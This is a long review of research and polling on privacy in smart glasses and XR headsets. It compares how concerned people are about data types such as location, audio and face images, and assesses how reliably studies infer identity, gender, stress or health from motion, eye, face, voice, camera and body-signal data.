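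Seventeen of the 21 participants were comfortable with location, and ten said they were used to sharing it, for example because their phones already collected it. Seven said they were used to sharing their heart rate, which fitness trackers measure. Most participants were also comfortable with body temperature, movement and maps of indoor spaces. Most were uncomfortable or had mixed feelings about the other ten types, especially face images (19 people), audio (17), bystanders' voiceprints (17), facial expressions (15) and brain waves (15).

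People feared that audio recordings would capture private conversations. One participant worried that sensitive remarks could be traced to the speaker and cause legal and social trouble. Another wanted photos and video to be taken only when they pressed a button. The camera's presence alone bothered some people. A participant who wore Snap's camera glasses to the beach said friends became nervous and asked whether they were being filmed.

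Face images raised a different objection, that the glasses would identify strangers to the wearer. One participant called this too personal and said they didn't need a device to tell them whether they recognised somebody. Still, eight of the 17 people who answered would use facial recognition on others, though only four of 16 would let others use it on them.

People associated voiceprints with impersonation. A criminal could use a copied voice to demand money from relatives or get past a security check. One participant suggested a "guest mode" that would not analyse visitors' voices.

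One participant said that measuring brain waves felt "a little bit like mind reading". Others expected advertisers to exploit the data or employers to misread it, and one thought that consumer headsets shouldn't measure brain waves at all. Some participants worried that software would misjudge people's facial expressions. An autistic participant pointed out that a system that scores faces can rate people as untrustworthy if they don't show emotion in the typical way. Another participant wanted to be able to think "that's disgusting" without anyone finding out.

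People were less sharply divided over eye tracking. Thirteen were uneasy about it, partly because of advertising, but a few thought the glasses could not work without eye tracking. Twelve worried about reaction-time data, and they objected most strongly after the interviewer described an insurer raising premiums for drivers who brake slowly.

Every participant set conditions on some kind of collection or use. The most common theme was what the data would be for, which came up 71 times. Participants who answered "comfortable" therefore often meant they were comfortable with a particular purpose.

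Gallardo and colleagues' study is small, and most participants were white and under 35. All of them were asked about the data types in the same order, and the researchers noticed that some gave shorter answers towards the end. But face images came eleventh and bystanders' voiceprints fourteenth, so tiredness is more likely to have reduced the concern participants expressed about these types than to have increased it.

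### Developers and recent polls

Even people who build XR apps can overlook sensitive data that their apps collect. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 professional XR developers for about 90 minutes each for *From Perception to Protection*. Before seeing any definitions, the developers named an average of 2.1 types of sensitive XR data that their own apps collected. After the researchers showed them nine types, with examples of what each can reveal, the average rose to 4.8.

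The developers then rated how sensitive the types were on a scale from 1 to 7. The median for all nine types combined was 5, which doesn't show how the types ranked, but the reasons for low ratings show which ones the developers took less seriously, including motion data. A developer of a gesture game said, "I think it's sensitive, but it's required for the application to work." Several others could not think of a way to misuse motion data or haptic feedback (the vibrations that a controller produces and the records of them), even after the presentation.

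Cai and colleagues consider it a mistake to treat a type of data as harmless because an app needs it or because its dangers are unfamiliar. The developers also rated unfamiliar attacks lower. Attacks they had already heard of got a median of 7 out of 7 for both importance and practicality, while attacks that were new to them got medians of 6 and 5. This could mean that the best-known attacks really are the most serious, but it also fits what the developers said about haptic data.

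Developers gave higher ratings to voice because people in a virtual room talk as they would face to face and forget that the app may be recording. They were also wary of cameras, which record the home from the user's viewpoint, and of room scans, which advertisers could use to learn what furniture somebody owns. The AR users had similar worries, although the developers were thinking as makers of the product rather than as users.

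Recent polls rarely compare data types. In answers collected between December 2024 and December 2025, YouGov found that 56% of American adults worry about companies using data from a wearable device to learn about their lifestyle, while 40% had privacy concerns about 5G. For wearables, YouGov asked about what a company could infer and didn't mention a particular sensor. Worry about wearables was around 55% in every age group, although the share who called limiting access to their data very important rose from 47% of those under 30 to 74% of those aged 65 and over.

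The *2026 Smart Glasses Market Report and Adoption Statistics* comes closest to comparing the data types. In the poll it reports, 78% of women and 65% of men were concerned about secret recording, and 80% of women and 70% of men were concerned about facial recognition. ConsumerAffairs' *Most Americans worry about being secretly recorded by smart wearables* (2026) puts overall concern about secret recording in the same poll at 72%. Concern about facial recognition was slightly higher among both sexes, but the gaps are too small to establish an order. The poll also measured concern about other people's glasses, not the respondent's own.

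### What recurs across the studies

The table's three main measures are a percentage of "very upset" answers, a count of people and an average position, so only the order within each column is comparable. The interview count combines uncomfortable and mixed answers, and "10 or fewer" means most participants were comfortable.

| Data type | Lee and colleagues: very upset, 2014 | Gallardo and colleagues: uneasy or mixed, of 21 people | Bozkir and Kasneci: mean concern rank, 2025 | Developers and polls, 2025–26 |
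|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 61–63% | 4 or fewer | 4.34 | No separate result |
| Video | 61–96%, depending on content | 13, with images | 4.50 | 72% worry about secret recording |
| Audio | 54–86%, depending on content | 17 | 4.94 | Developers stress risk of open microphones |
| Images | 61–93%, depending on content | 13, with video | 5.35 | No separate result |
| Face images | Not asked | 19 | Not asked | Facial recognition worries 80% of women, 70% of men |
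| Voiceprints | Not asked | 13 (own), 17 (bystanders') | Not asked | No separate result |
| Facial expressions | Not asked | 15 | Not asked | No separate result |
| Eye tracking | 41% | 13 | 5.67 | No separate result |
| Brain waves | Not asked | 15 | 5.84 | No separate result |
| Movements | Not asked | 10 or fewer | 6.55 | Some developers rated motion low |
| Heart rate | 28% | 10 or fewer | 7.86 | No separate result |
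| Reaction times | Not asked | 12 | 7.94 | No separate result |
| Virtual spaces or objects | Not asked | 13 | 8.63 | No separate result |
| Body temperature | Not asked | 10 or fewer | 9.05 | No separate result |

Recordings of people caused strong concern in all three studies, though their methods differed. Video and audio were near the top of the German ranking, recorded conversations and home videos upset most Americans in 2014, and the AR users were more uneasy about audio than about almost anything else. Heart rate ranked low in all three studies, and body temperature ranked low in the two that included it. Eye tracking ranked between recordings and heart rate in the two surveys, but the AR users were about as uneasy about it as about video.

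Identifying people from their faces or voices probably belongs near the top as well. It troubled nearly all the AR users, and the 2026 poll suggests the same for faces. The German survey's list included neither face images nor voiceprints, so it could not have shown this.

The two studies agree less about brain waves. Most AR users were uneasy about them, but some German participants ranked them near the top and others near the bottom. The studies also differ on virtual worlds, probably because they asked different questions. Gallardo and colleagues asked about the virtual places a person visits, and one participant feared that outsiders would identify members of a virtual space for transgender people. The German label, "virtual objects' states", sounds more like it refers to details such as the position of a chair.

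### Why location comes first in one study and is the most accepted in another

The German survey and the American interviews may have measured different things, since a ranking shows only relative concern. First place is therefore less alarming than it sounds, but this does not explain the order. Of the 21 interviewees, 17 were comfortable with location data and 17 were not fully comfortable with audio, so at least 13 must belong to both groups. If those 13 had ranked the types by discomfort, they would have put audio above location. Only an estimated 44% did so in the German survey. If the same percentage applied to the interviewees, a group of 21 would include 13 or more such people about one time in 13. Chance is therefore a possible explanation, but not the most likely one.

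Location-based games may have made participants more comfortable sharing their location, since a player of Pokémon GO has already agreed to this in order to play. Gallardo and colleagues list this among their limitations. Of their 21 participants, 13 used such games and 17 were comfortable with location, so at least four of those who were comfortable were not players. Lee and colleagues, whose participants were ordinary internet users, also found people less upset about location than about recorded conversations. The games may have raised the number who were comfortable by a few, but they probably did not create the pattern.

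The interviewees were all current AR users. In the German survey, only 96 of the 1,036 participants used XR at the time, although 190 had owned XR glasses at some point, more than the "handful" of owners that Bozkir and Kasneci mention in their limitations. Experience could make people less worried about location, but the effect would have to be specific to location, because the interviewees were wary of audio, video and eye tracking.

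Familiarity with phones has better support, since ten interviewees gave it as a reason without being asked to compare devices. But German participants presumably carried phones too, so familiarity alone cannot explain why the two groups differ. The way each study asked about concern must also matter. People asked how they feel about new glasses collecting their location naturally compare the glasses with what they already have, and conclude that little changes. People who drag data types into order of concern are more likely to think about how much harm each could do, and that harm is no smaller because a phone already collects the data. Bozkir and colleagues found no sign that concern about eye tracking differed between smartphones and AR glasses, which also suggests that a familiar device does not by itself make sensitive data seem safe.

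Ignorance of the risk does not fully explain why the interviewees were comfortable sharing their location. The interviewer's prepared example of harm from location data was that it can reveal a person's habits and relationships, and almost nobody changed their mind about any data type after hearing such an example. Five interviewees also brought up stalking at some point. They understood that location data can be dangerous if the wrong people get it, but apparently did not include the glasses' maker or a map app among them.

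Nationality is harder to rule out. Participants in both American studies found recorded speech more troubling than location, and only those in the German study found the reverse. Attitudes to wearables do vary between countries. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* reports that forum participants in the United States and India both wanted control over their data but disagreed about government and institutional oversight. That disagreement is weak evidence that nationality affects concern about location, though. The order of the other data types hardly changed between the 2014 American survey and the 2025 German one, with video above audio, audio above eye tracking and eye tracking above heart rate. If German participants differ from Americans, the difference seems to be specific to location.

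The year of the study explains the differences even less. Location ranked in the middle for concern in 2014, was well accepted in the interviews published in 2023, and ranked first in 2025. A steady rise or fall in public concern would not produce this pattern, although a scandal shortly before the German survey could have pushed location up.

The remaining factor is what people pictured when they read each label, and "audio" is an especially vague one. In the 2014 survey, location scored higher than a device's own sounds, about the same as surrounding sound and much lower than phone calls. The German participants had just read about a voice assistant, so many may have pictured short commands. In the interviews, the prepared example of harm from audio was a secret recording of private conversations. This difference alone could reverse the order of audio and location.

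The recipient could also affect how location ranks. In the averaged figures from Lee and colleagues, publishing someone's location was about as upsetting as publishing their conversations (84% and 85%). When only the app's server received the data, the figures were 28% for location and 55% for conversations. Concern about location therefore depends much more on the recipient than concern about recorded speech does, perhaps because a stranger could use your location to find you, while an app can use it to give you directions.

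Neither the German ranking nor the opening question in the interviews specified who would receive the data. AR users would easily have thought of the apps they already used. German participants had more reason to think of a stranger, because they had just answered questions about outsiders getting into the system and misusing personal information. Nobody recorded which recipient either group had in mind, so this explanation is an inference. However, it is the only one of these explanations for which a single study shows location's position changing enough to account for the difference. The 2014 figures suggest that location would have dropped well below recorded conversations if Bozkir and Kasneci had said that only the app's server would receive the data.

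## What can be inferred from each kind of data

Participants in the German survey ranked movements seventh of the twelve data types, but movement is among the data types best documented for identifying people. In a 2023 study, software used 100 seconds of head and hand motion to pick the right person out of 55,541 players. Evidence on the other data types is uneven. Many eye- and face-tracking studies involve small groups in laboratories, while engineers developed voice and face recognition for phones and ordinary cameras.

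The method is much the same for every data type. A sensor produces a raw signal, such as the position of the head many times a second. Software condenses the signal into features, a shorter list of numbers such as the highest and average position in each second. A model, meaning a program that learns from examples, then looks for patterns that link the features to known answers, such as people's names or genders. Given new features, it returns the answer that fits best. Errors in the examples carry over into its guesses.

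Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), reviewed 134 papers on the privacy of motion data from XR headsets, including eye and face movements. Sixty-two of the papers test ways an attacker could learn something private from the data. The review sorts the risks into five categories.

| Risk | What someone could learn | Attack papers, of 62 |
|---|---|---|
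| Recognition | Who a person is, or that two accounts belong to the same person | 49 |
| Demographics | Gender, age, race, income, education | 8 |
| Health and physiology | Illnesses, impairments, heart rate, blood pressure, breathing | 8 |
| Cognitive and affective states | Attention, stress, emotion | 7 |
| Behaviour, intent and preference | Future actions, purchase intent, interests | 3 |

The counts add up to more than 62 because seven papers cover several risks. They reflect how much researchers have studied each risk, so a low count doesn't mean a low risk. An attacker can often use the same data and learning method to infer different things. For example, a model that learns to identify people can learn to guess their gender if the attacker relabels the training examples.

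### Head, hand and body motion

A virtual-reality system usually tracks the position and orientation of the headset and two hand controllers, typically 60 to 144 times a second.

*Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users* (Nair, Guo and colleagues, 2023) used recordings of Beat Saber, a game in which players slice flying blocks in time to music. Players had uploaded 2.67 million of these recordings to BeatLeader, a leaderboard where other players could check the scores.

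Nair and colleagues took the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation of 21 streams of numbers, seven for each tracked object, over the second before each cut and again over the second after it. This gave 105 features for each second. They added 22 features that described the block and how the player hit it, then fed all 232 into a gradient-boosting model, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

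The researchers used five minutes of play per person as training data. A single model that chose among all 55,541 players would have needed nearly four terabytes of memory, so they trained ten models on about 5,500 players each. They then shuffled the players into ten new groups, trained again, and combined the probabilities from both rounds. They used a last set of models to separate players whom the others tended to confuse.

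Two seconds of motion data were enough to identify the correct player 48% of the time. Accuracy rose to 73% with ten seconds, 93% with a minute and 94.33% with 100 seconds. Random guessing would be right about 0.0018% of the time. At the highest accuracy, about 3,150 players were still misidentified.

Body size explains part of this success. Each bit of information halves the number of candidates, so identifying one person among 55,541 takes about 16 bits (log₂ 55,541 ≈ 15.8). The eight most useful features mostly reflect height and arm length and supply about 12 bits, enough to distinguish about 4,000 people. The rest has to come from how people move. Motion features accounted for 74% of the information the model used. Practice also made players easier to recognise. The model identified more than 99.5% of players with at least 100 recordings and did significantly worse on those with five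 or fewer.

Nair and colleagues tested the model on separate play sessions, almost always from different days, which is harder than matching two halves of one recording. Other conditions favoured the attacker. Everyone performed the same task, the model had data on every block, and all the players cared enough about their scores to install an add-on. The model could also only identify people as players in its training data, so it would have misidentified a complete stranger as one of them. Nair and colleagues caution that the result may not carry over to other kinds of apps.

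Later work has addressed several of these limits. A fixed list of names is a practical obstacle because new users appear every day. *Versatile User Identification in Extended Reality using Pretrained Similarity-Learning* (2023) instead trains a model to judge how similar two recordings are. The model can then recognise new people from a reference recording without retraining.

People become harder to recognise from their recordings as time passes, which helps protect their privacy. Miller, Nair and colleagues (2024) found that a model is very accurate when it is trained and tested on recordings made close together, and that both the amount of training data and the delay before the test affect its accuracy. Accuracy measured within a single afternoon is therefore a poor guide to how well a model would recognise someone months later.

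In *Motion-Based User Identification across XR and Metaverse Applications*, Schach, Rack and colleagues (2025) recorded 49 people in four games with different movements and in a social app with no set task, to examine how well two leading methods of identifying people by their movements generalise across apps. Nobody has shown recognition across apps on a scale close to that of the Beat Saber study, so the evidence for recognition within one app is much stronger.

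An attacker may not need motion data to identify a user. *Movement- and Traffic-based User Identification in Commercial Virtual Reality Applications* (2025) identified users of four commercial games with about 80% accuracy from network traffic alone. When movement data was added, accuracy was more than 80% in all four games and about 98% in two. Simple attempts to obscure motion data have worked poorly. In one experiment, identification stayed nearly perfect after researchers added noise, lowered the frame rate, rounded the numbers or removed some of the tracked dimensions.

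### Personal attributes from ordinary apps

In *VR ProfiLens*, Jarin, Figueira and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary apps produce enough data to profile users. They had 20 people use ten popular apps on a Meta Quest Pro headset, which tracks the eyes, face, head and hands. The apps included Beat Saber, two social apps, two flight simulators and Gorilla Tag, in which players move by pushing off the ground with their hands. Each person spent three to four hours providing data and then filled in a survey about themselves.

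The researchers split the data into one-second blocks and computed the same five statistics for each block as in the Beat Saber study. They trained a separate model for each attribute, type of sensor and group of similar apps, and tested each model only on people left out of its training data. The results are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of the model's "yes" predictions that are right) with recall (the share of real "yes" cases that the model finds). A perfect score is 100%.

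Scores for inferring gender from body motion ranged from 65% in the flight simulators to 94% in Beat Saber. Scores for height, which allowed an error of 5 cm, ranged from 44% in the flight simulators to 100% in Beat Saber. The activity explains much of the difference, because people who play sitting down don't reveal their standing height. Body motion revealed little about introversion, with scores of 45% to 65%. Tracking the 26 joints of each bare hand gave scores of 61% to 87% for gender and 54% to 82% for anxiety.

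Jarin and colleagues found that models for gender and fitness drew on the headset's highest position, which is close to the wearer's height. Models for stress and anxiety relied more on how the head and controllers turned and moved. Hiding a user's true height might weaken guesses about gender and fitness, but would do much less to hide stress.

### What a score means when the sample is 20 people

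Eleven of the 20 participants were men and nine were women, so guessing "man" for everyone would be 55% accurate. Suppose a model classifies 17 of the 20 correctly, an accuracy of 85%. Coin-flipping would do that well less than once in 700 tries, so the result is unlikely to be luck. But with only 20 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 95%, so the model's true accuracy might be excellent or only modestly better than guessing "man" for everyone.

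A lower score is much easier to reach by luck. Random guessing between two answers gets at least 14 of 20 right (70%) about one time in 17. Jarin and colleagues tested 24 attributes with two possible answers, using four types of sensor and seven groups of apps. If every model's answers were random guesses, about 39 of these 672 combinations would still reach 70%. Thousands of one-second blocks don't solve this problem, because blocks from the same person are not independent evidence.

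Uneven groups cause a further difficulty. Sixteen participants described themselves as organised and four as unorganised, so answering "organised" every time is 80% accurate. F1 makes this rule look even better. Its precision is 80% and its recall is 100%, which gives

F1 = 2 × 0.80 × 1.00 / (0.80 + 1.00) = 89%.

Models using body motion data scored between 70% and 95% for this attribute, but only three of the seven app groups beat 89%, the score from always guessing the same answer. If the researchers averaged the F1 scores for both answers, that rule would score only 44%, and the models would compare better. The researchers describe F1 as a measure that captures both precision and recall, which fits either calculation. Models using eye data scored only 48% to 66%, so a high score was not automatic.

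Testing a model on unseen people doesn't remove coincidences from such a small group. If three of the four unorganised participants happened to be short, a model could use height to "detect" disorganisation, and it would still do well on participants it had not seen because the coincidence is present across the whole sample. All the participants were between 20 and 40 years old, with graduate-level education and an academic interest in computing, so patterns among them may not hold for other people.

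The gender and height results are more believable than the others because they have an obvious physical cause. The claims about personality depend mostly on the few people who gave the less common answer.

Identification scores need a different baseline from yes-or-no scores. A random guess among 20 names is right 5% of the time, so 50% accuracy is ten times better than chance, whereas 50% on a yes-or-no question with evenly split answers is no better than guessing. Ibragimov and colleagues recommend that researchers report accuracy for several group sizes, and found only one paper in their collection that did.

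### Eye tracking

Software divides an eye tracker's record into fixations, when the eye rests on something, and saccades, the quick jumps between them. It also records blinks and pupil size.

Steil, Hagestedt and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-Aware Eye Tracking Using Differential Privacy*, had 20 people read a comic, an online newspaper and a textbook in a virtual-reality headset, for about ten minutes each. They computed 52 features over 30-second windows and trained a support vector machine, a model that draws a boundary between groups of examples. The model classified each window, and the most common classification became the result for that person.

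It took a lot of random noise to hide who was reading. With a moderate amount, a model still named the right reader half the time, compared with 5% for a random guess. With much more noise, its accuracy fell to 6.4%, while software could still tell which type of document people were reading about 70% of the time (chance would be 33%). At a similar level of noise, guesses about gender also fell close to chance.

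These conditions made identification easy. The model was trained on the first half of each document and tested on the second half, so a person's mood, tiredness and headset fit hardly changed between the two. The test of the protection was also easy, because the attacker had trained only on unprotected data. Ibragimov and colleagues report that attackers who know about a protection and adapt to it consistently do better.

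Eye data was the weakest source in *VR ProfiLens*. Scores for gender ranged from 55% to 66%, and adding eye data to motion and face data raised some results by only 2% to 5%. Part of the reason may be that Jarin and colleagues summarised eye position and direction in one-second blocks, which are too short to capture much of a reading pattern, and did not include pupil size. The result shows that simple summaries of gaze reveal little about a user's traits, but longer recordings and purpose-built features might reveal more.

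Medical and psychological research has linked eye movements to Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease and schizophrenia, and pupil size to mental effort and interest. A difference between groups of patients and healthy people is not enough to diagnose an individual, because the two groups can overlap considerably. Pupils also respond to light, so software has to distinguish changes caused by brightness from those caused by effort or interest. But people rarely control their eye movements deliberately, so a wearer would find it hard to hide anything the movements reveal.

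### Facial expression

A headset that tracks the face uses inward-facing cameras but gives apps numbers rather than pictures. The Quest Pro gives them 64 numbers, each describing one facial movement, such as how far the jaw has moved sideways. Jarin and colleagues turned these numbers into 320 features per second.

The F1 scores were high for some attributes: 78% to 86% for ethnicity, 65% to 88% for being under or over 30, and 82% to 94% for stress. But the small samples make these scores hard to interpret. For ethnicity, the model chose only between "Asian" and "other", and 13 of the 20 participants were Asian, so always answering "Asian" would score 79%. Of the 17 people who answered the question about stress, 13 said yes, so always answering "yes" would score 87%.

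Participants reported only once whether they had felt stressed during the study, so the stress model learned to separate people who said yes from people who said no, not to detect when someone became stressed. The researchers also grouped facial movements under labels such as "fear" and "disgust", but a wrinkled nose doesn't establish what a person feels.

Combining motion and face data should help an attacker, and Jarin and colleagues report gains of 8% to 30% for several attributes. But some scores fell, such as fear of heights, which dropped from 81% to 68% in the two apps where users mostly handle objects. Adding a useful source of data shouldn't cause such a drop, so swings of this size probably reflect the small sample. When eye data was added as well, the fitness scores became identical to those for eye data alone in all seven app groups, which looks like a copying error.

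Few other researchers have studied facial movement. Ibragimov and colleagues counted only one attack paper that used it, an earlier study by Jarin and others. The evidence is therefore limited, though the scores look as good as those for motion.

### Audio

Microphone recordings support two quite different inferences: who is speaking, and what their words reveal about them.

To recognise a speaker, software cuts the recording into slices of a few hundredths of a second and measures the energy at different pitches. A neural network trained on many speakers converts these measurements into a voiceprint. Voiceprints from the same person should be closer together than those from different people. The software compares a new voiceprint with stored ones and reports a match when the distance falls below a chosen limit. Without a stored recording linked to a name, the software can only match clips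 of the same voice.

Speaker recognition, which identifies people by their voices, is well established, and banks have used it to check customers on the phone. It is less reliable with short remarks, street noise or people talking over each other, and a copied voice can fool it. On smart glasses, microphones that favour the wearer should record the wearer more clearly than bystanders. But recognition would add most for bystanders, because the wearer has usually signed in to an account and the company already knows who that is.

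Spoken words can reveal more than the sound of the voice. Speech recognition turns a recording into text, and a language model can pick out names, employers, illnesses or travel plans. People sometimes state such details outright, for example by saying that they are seeing a cancer specialist on Tuesday. The main errors are misheard words and remarks taken out of context, such as a joke or a line from a film. Software can also try to guess emotion or illness from the sound of a voice, but a cold, a strong accent or a bad microphone can mislead it.

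### Camera images, including place and identity

Face recognition software finds a face in a picture, straightens and crops it, and uses a neural network to convert it into a list of numbers. It then searches a database for the closest match. The software can correctly identify only people whose faces are in the database, so access to a large collection of named photographs matters as much as the camera.

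False matches also become more common as the database grows. If software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, a false match is extremely unlikely in a search of 20 colleagues' photographs, but a search of ten million online profiles would produce about ten on average. A stricter matching threshold would remove many of these but miss more true matches. An attacker can avoid much of this trade-off by narrowing the search, for example to people who work in a particular building.

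A turned head, poor light, distance and motion blur all make face recognition less accurate. It is much easier with clear photographs taken across a table, and people have already combined camera glasses with face search. People can also be identified by their gait, and the defences that Ibragimov and colleagues review include a 2023 system that protects it in mixed-reality video. A name badge, a number plate or a letter on a desk can identify someone more reliably than their face or gait.

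Software can work out where a picture was taken by reading a street sign or shop name, recognising a landmark, or matching distinctive points in the picture to photographs with known locations. Matching can also show which way the camera faced. It requires earlier pictures of the same place, so it usually fails inside a private home, and it is less reliable among rows of similar buildings. A headset that has mapped a living room can recognise the room again, but the map alone doesn't contain the address.

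General AI models make it easier to draw inferences from images because they can describe a scene without special training for each question. A photograph of a kitchen can suggest how many people live there, what they eat and which medicines they take. These guesses are often plausible but uncertain, since the pills may belong to a guest. Repeated images are more reliable. A series of timestamped pictures of front doors can show where the wearer sleeps and works, although a single picture reveals little.

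### Body signals

Products that measure the body directly need little inference to obtain a heart rate. A watch shines light into the skin, and software counts the peaks in the light that returns, one for each pulse. Movement or a loose strap can spoil the reading. Inferring from heart rate that someone is ill, anxious or attracted to somebody is far less certain, because exercise and coffee also raise it.

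Headsets without a heart sensor may still pick up vital signs through their motion sensors. Each heartbeat moves the head very slightly, and breathing adds a slower movement. Software can filter the motion signal for rhythms in the right range and then look for a regular beat. Ibragimov and colleagues review several papers on this approach, including *FaceReader* (2023), on obtaining vital signs from AR and VR motion sensors, and a 2025 analysis of blood pressure leakage. Another 2025 paper uses the vibrations of vital signs to recognise the wearer.

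Measuring a heartbeat from movement should work best when the wearer keeps still, because walking, talking or playing Beat Saber produces much larger movements. Only eight attack papers cover health and physiology, so there is much less evidence than for identity. Eye or head movements allow a guess about attention, but measuring brain activity requires electrodes.

Health inferences are also less reliable when the condition is rare. Suppose a model correctly flags 85% of people who have a condition and correctly clears 85% of those who don't. If 2% of 10,000 users have it, the model flags 170 of those 200 people and 1,470 of the 9,800 others. Only about one in ten flagged users would have the condition. Such a model may be useless for diagnosis, but an advertiser or an insurer could still act on its results, and the people wrongly flagged might never find out.

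### From the laboratory to an app

Researchers who collect their own data can record every sensor at once, as Jarin and colleagues did by modifying ALVR, an open-source program that streams PC games to a headset. An ordinary app receives only the data the platform passes on, so what it can infer depends on which data that is.

Ibragimov and colleagues distinguish three positions from which someone can get the data. The maker of the device or its operating system receives the best data, before any software protection applies, but is also easy to hold responsible. App developers receive live data through the platform, and other users can film someone's avatar, the figure that represents them in a shared virtual space, and estimate its movements. Finally, anyone can study published recordings, as Nair and colleagues did. Changing an avatar's face and name does not hide the player's height or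 way of moving.

Jarin and colleagues examined 20 popular apps on SteamVR, the games company Valve's PC platform, and on Meta's Quest store. Quest apps must pass permission checks before they get hand, eye or face data. SteamVR apps need no such permission while running, and their privacy policies disclosed nothing about collecting sensor data. Some Quest apps that mainly involve handling objects either lacked a privacy disclosure or stated that they collect data for advertising and share it with third parties. There is therefore often no technical barrier to inferring users' health or character, though these findings don't prove that any company does so.

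Motion data from the headset and controllers is the hardest to withhold, because a game needs it to respond to the player. A multiplayer game must also send it to a server and on to other players so that they can see the avatar move. Nair and colleagues worked with this kind of data, so their result is a better guide to what a game company could do than a laboratory study that needs special equipment. A company would also have many more users than the researchers who studied 20 people, and its accounts may already contain an age, a gender or a purchase history that it could learn from.

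Recognizing people from headset recordings would be harder in practice because users change headsets, share them with relatives, switch between sitting and standing, and open several accounts. A game company has little reason to identify someone who has already logged in. Recognition matters more when a person wants to keep two accounts separate, or when a company obtains recordings from elsewhere.

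The motion results do not transfer directly to camera glasses. Without hand controllers or a map of the room, the glasses cannot directly measure the wearer's height or reach, which were the most useful individual features in the Beat Saber study. The larger risks from camera glasses come from pictures and sound, which can identify people who never wore them. For headsets, the best-tested risk is that movement data links accounts a user thought were separate.

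The table gives the strongest inference for each data type, and the strength of evidence refers only to that inference.

| Data type | Strongest demonstrated inference | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Head, hand and body motion | Identity: the right player among 55,541, 94% of the time (Nair and colleagues) | Strong within one game; much less certain between apps and after long gaps |
| Eye tracking | Identity: the right reader among 20, half the time even with added noise (Steil and colleagues) | Moderate; the test used the same reading session, and ordinary apps revealed little about personal traits |
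| Facial expression | Age group, with scores up to 88% (Jarin and colleagues) | Weak; 20 people with narrow backgrounds |
| Audio | The content of speech, and the speaker's identity where a named recording exists | Strong for clear recordings; less certain for bystanders in noisy places |
| Camera images | A person's identity where a named photograph exists, and place from signs or landmarks | Strong for clear images; false matches increase with the size of the database |
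| Body signals | Heart rate from a watch; vital signs from headset motion (papers reviewed by Ibragimov and colleagues) | Strong for a watch's pulse reading; limited for headset motion; weak for illness or emotion |

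## Whether people know what can be extracted and inferred

Most people in Bozkir and Kasneci's survey correctly identified the data types that XR headsets can collect, but the question was easy and the text they had just read contained several of the answers. Fewer people seem to know what software can infer from the data. The evidence on that comes mainly from studies of phones, fitness trackers and voice recordings, because nobody seems to have tested owners of smart glasses.

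### What participants thought the glasses could extract

After ranking the twelve data types, participants saw them again in random order and marked each one "Possible" or "Not possible" to extract with the glasses in the study. Most chose "Possible" for nine types, but they were split on heart rate, body temperature and brain waves. Bozkir and Kasneci charted the answers without testing them for significance, and concluded that participants understood the technology's capabilities well.

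The table compares the answers with devices on sale and with the text that participants had read.

| Data type | Participants' answer | Devices on sale in late 2026 | Mentioned in the text they read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | Mostly "possible" | All | Yes |
| Images and videos | Mostly "possible" | All camera glasses and mixed-reality headsets | Yes, though the virtual-reality version mentioned only virtual scenes |
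| Eye tracking | Mostly "possible" | Galaxy XR and Vision Pro, but not Quest 3 or Meta's glasses | Yes |
| Virtual objects' states | Mostly "possible" | Headsets and display glasses | Partly; it described virtual content |
| Text | Mostly "possible" | Any device with a voice assistant that transcribes speech | Partly; it described spoken commands or a chatbot |
| Location | Mostly "possible" | Through the phone or nearby networks | No |
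| Movements | Mostly "possible" | All | No |
| Reaction times | Mostly "possible" | Any device that logs events and responses | No |
| Heart rate | Divided | Through a watch; some estimates from headset motion | Only as "your own state" |
| Body temperature | Divided | Skin temperature through a watch | Only as "your own state" |
| Brain waves | Divided | Not built into the Galaxy XR or Ray-Ban Meta | Only as "your own state" |

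Participants had to work out whether the devices' data could reveal their location, movements and reaction times. Phones already record location and movements. Reaction times are a better test of what people know because no sensor measures them, and software has to compute them from the delay between an event and the user's response. Most participants got this right, which is the best support for Bozkir and Kasneci's conclusion.

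The rest of the question did little to test what people knew. Some headset can extract each of the nine types, so a person who ticked "Possible" for all twelve items would have got all nine right without knowing anything. The ranking question just before it also listed the twelve items as "data types associated with" the glasses, which suggests that the glasses collect them all. A better test would include a few decoys, such as blood sugar, that no headset can read.

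The right answer also depends on the device. Someone who says that glasses can track the eyes would be right about some models but wrong about Ray-Ban Metas.

Nobody can say whether the answers on the three disputed types were right, because the glasses were imaginary. People who took "your own state" literally had good reason to say yes, and people thinking of current products had good reason to say no to brain waves. Researchers don't agree either. *Usable Privacy in Virtual Worlds* (Paneva, Winterhalter and colleagues, 2025) lists heart rate and electroencephalography (recording brain activity through electrodes) among the data that state-of-the-art headsets already provide. Bozkir and Kasneci support their account of what headsets can do with the specifications of a single model, the Varjo XR-4.

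Heart rate is the hardest case. Researchers who need a dependable pulse reading still add a sensor. *egoEMOTION* (2025) used one in the nose pad of Project Aria, Meta's research glasses, and *FRAME VR* (2026) used one alongside a Quest Pro. But software can also estimate a pulse from a headset's motion sensors, and *Beyond the Headset* (2026), a review of XR security in healthcare, reports low average errors for one attack that does this. The answer "not possible" is therefore wrong, even though most headsets have no dedicated pulse sensor. *When VR Meets BCI* (2026) extends the approach to information related to brain waves. This makes a flat "no" harder to defend, though the information is still far from what electrodes record.

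### Knowing the signal without knowing the inference

The survey had no question about inference. A participant could correctly say that glasses extract movements without knowing that movements can identify the wearer.

Nair and other researchers built an escape-room game to harvest players' data, and Paneva and colleagues used four of its rooms in design sessions. In one, the player reads letters off coloured test plates to find a password, and the letters they can make out reveal whether they are colour-blind. In another, they copy poses shown on a wall, which reveals their wingspan. A third has the password written in several foreign languages, and the player's gaze shows which ones they recognise. A player could know that the headset tracks eyes and hands and still not notice any of these tests.

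Public awareness has been measured most clearly for voice recordings. Kröger, Gellrich and colleagues (2022), in *Personal information inference from voice recordings*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 683 people in the United Kingdom about what voice analysis can reveal, such as a speaker's origin, health or personality. Awareness was generally low. ZME Science's *Smart voices* reports that only 18.7% were at least "somewhat aware" that recordings can reveal something about physical or mental health, and that about 42.5% had not thought it possible. People with experience in computer science or IT security were not much more aware.

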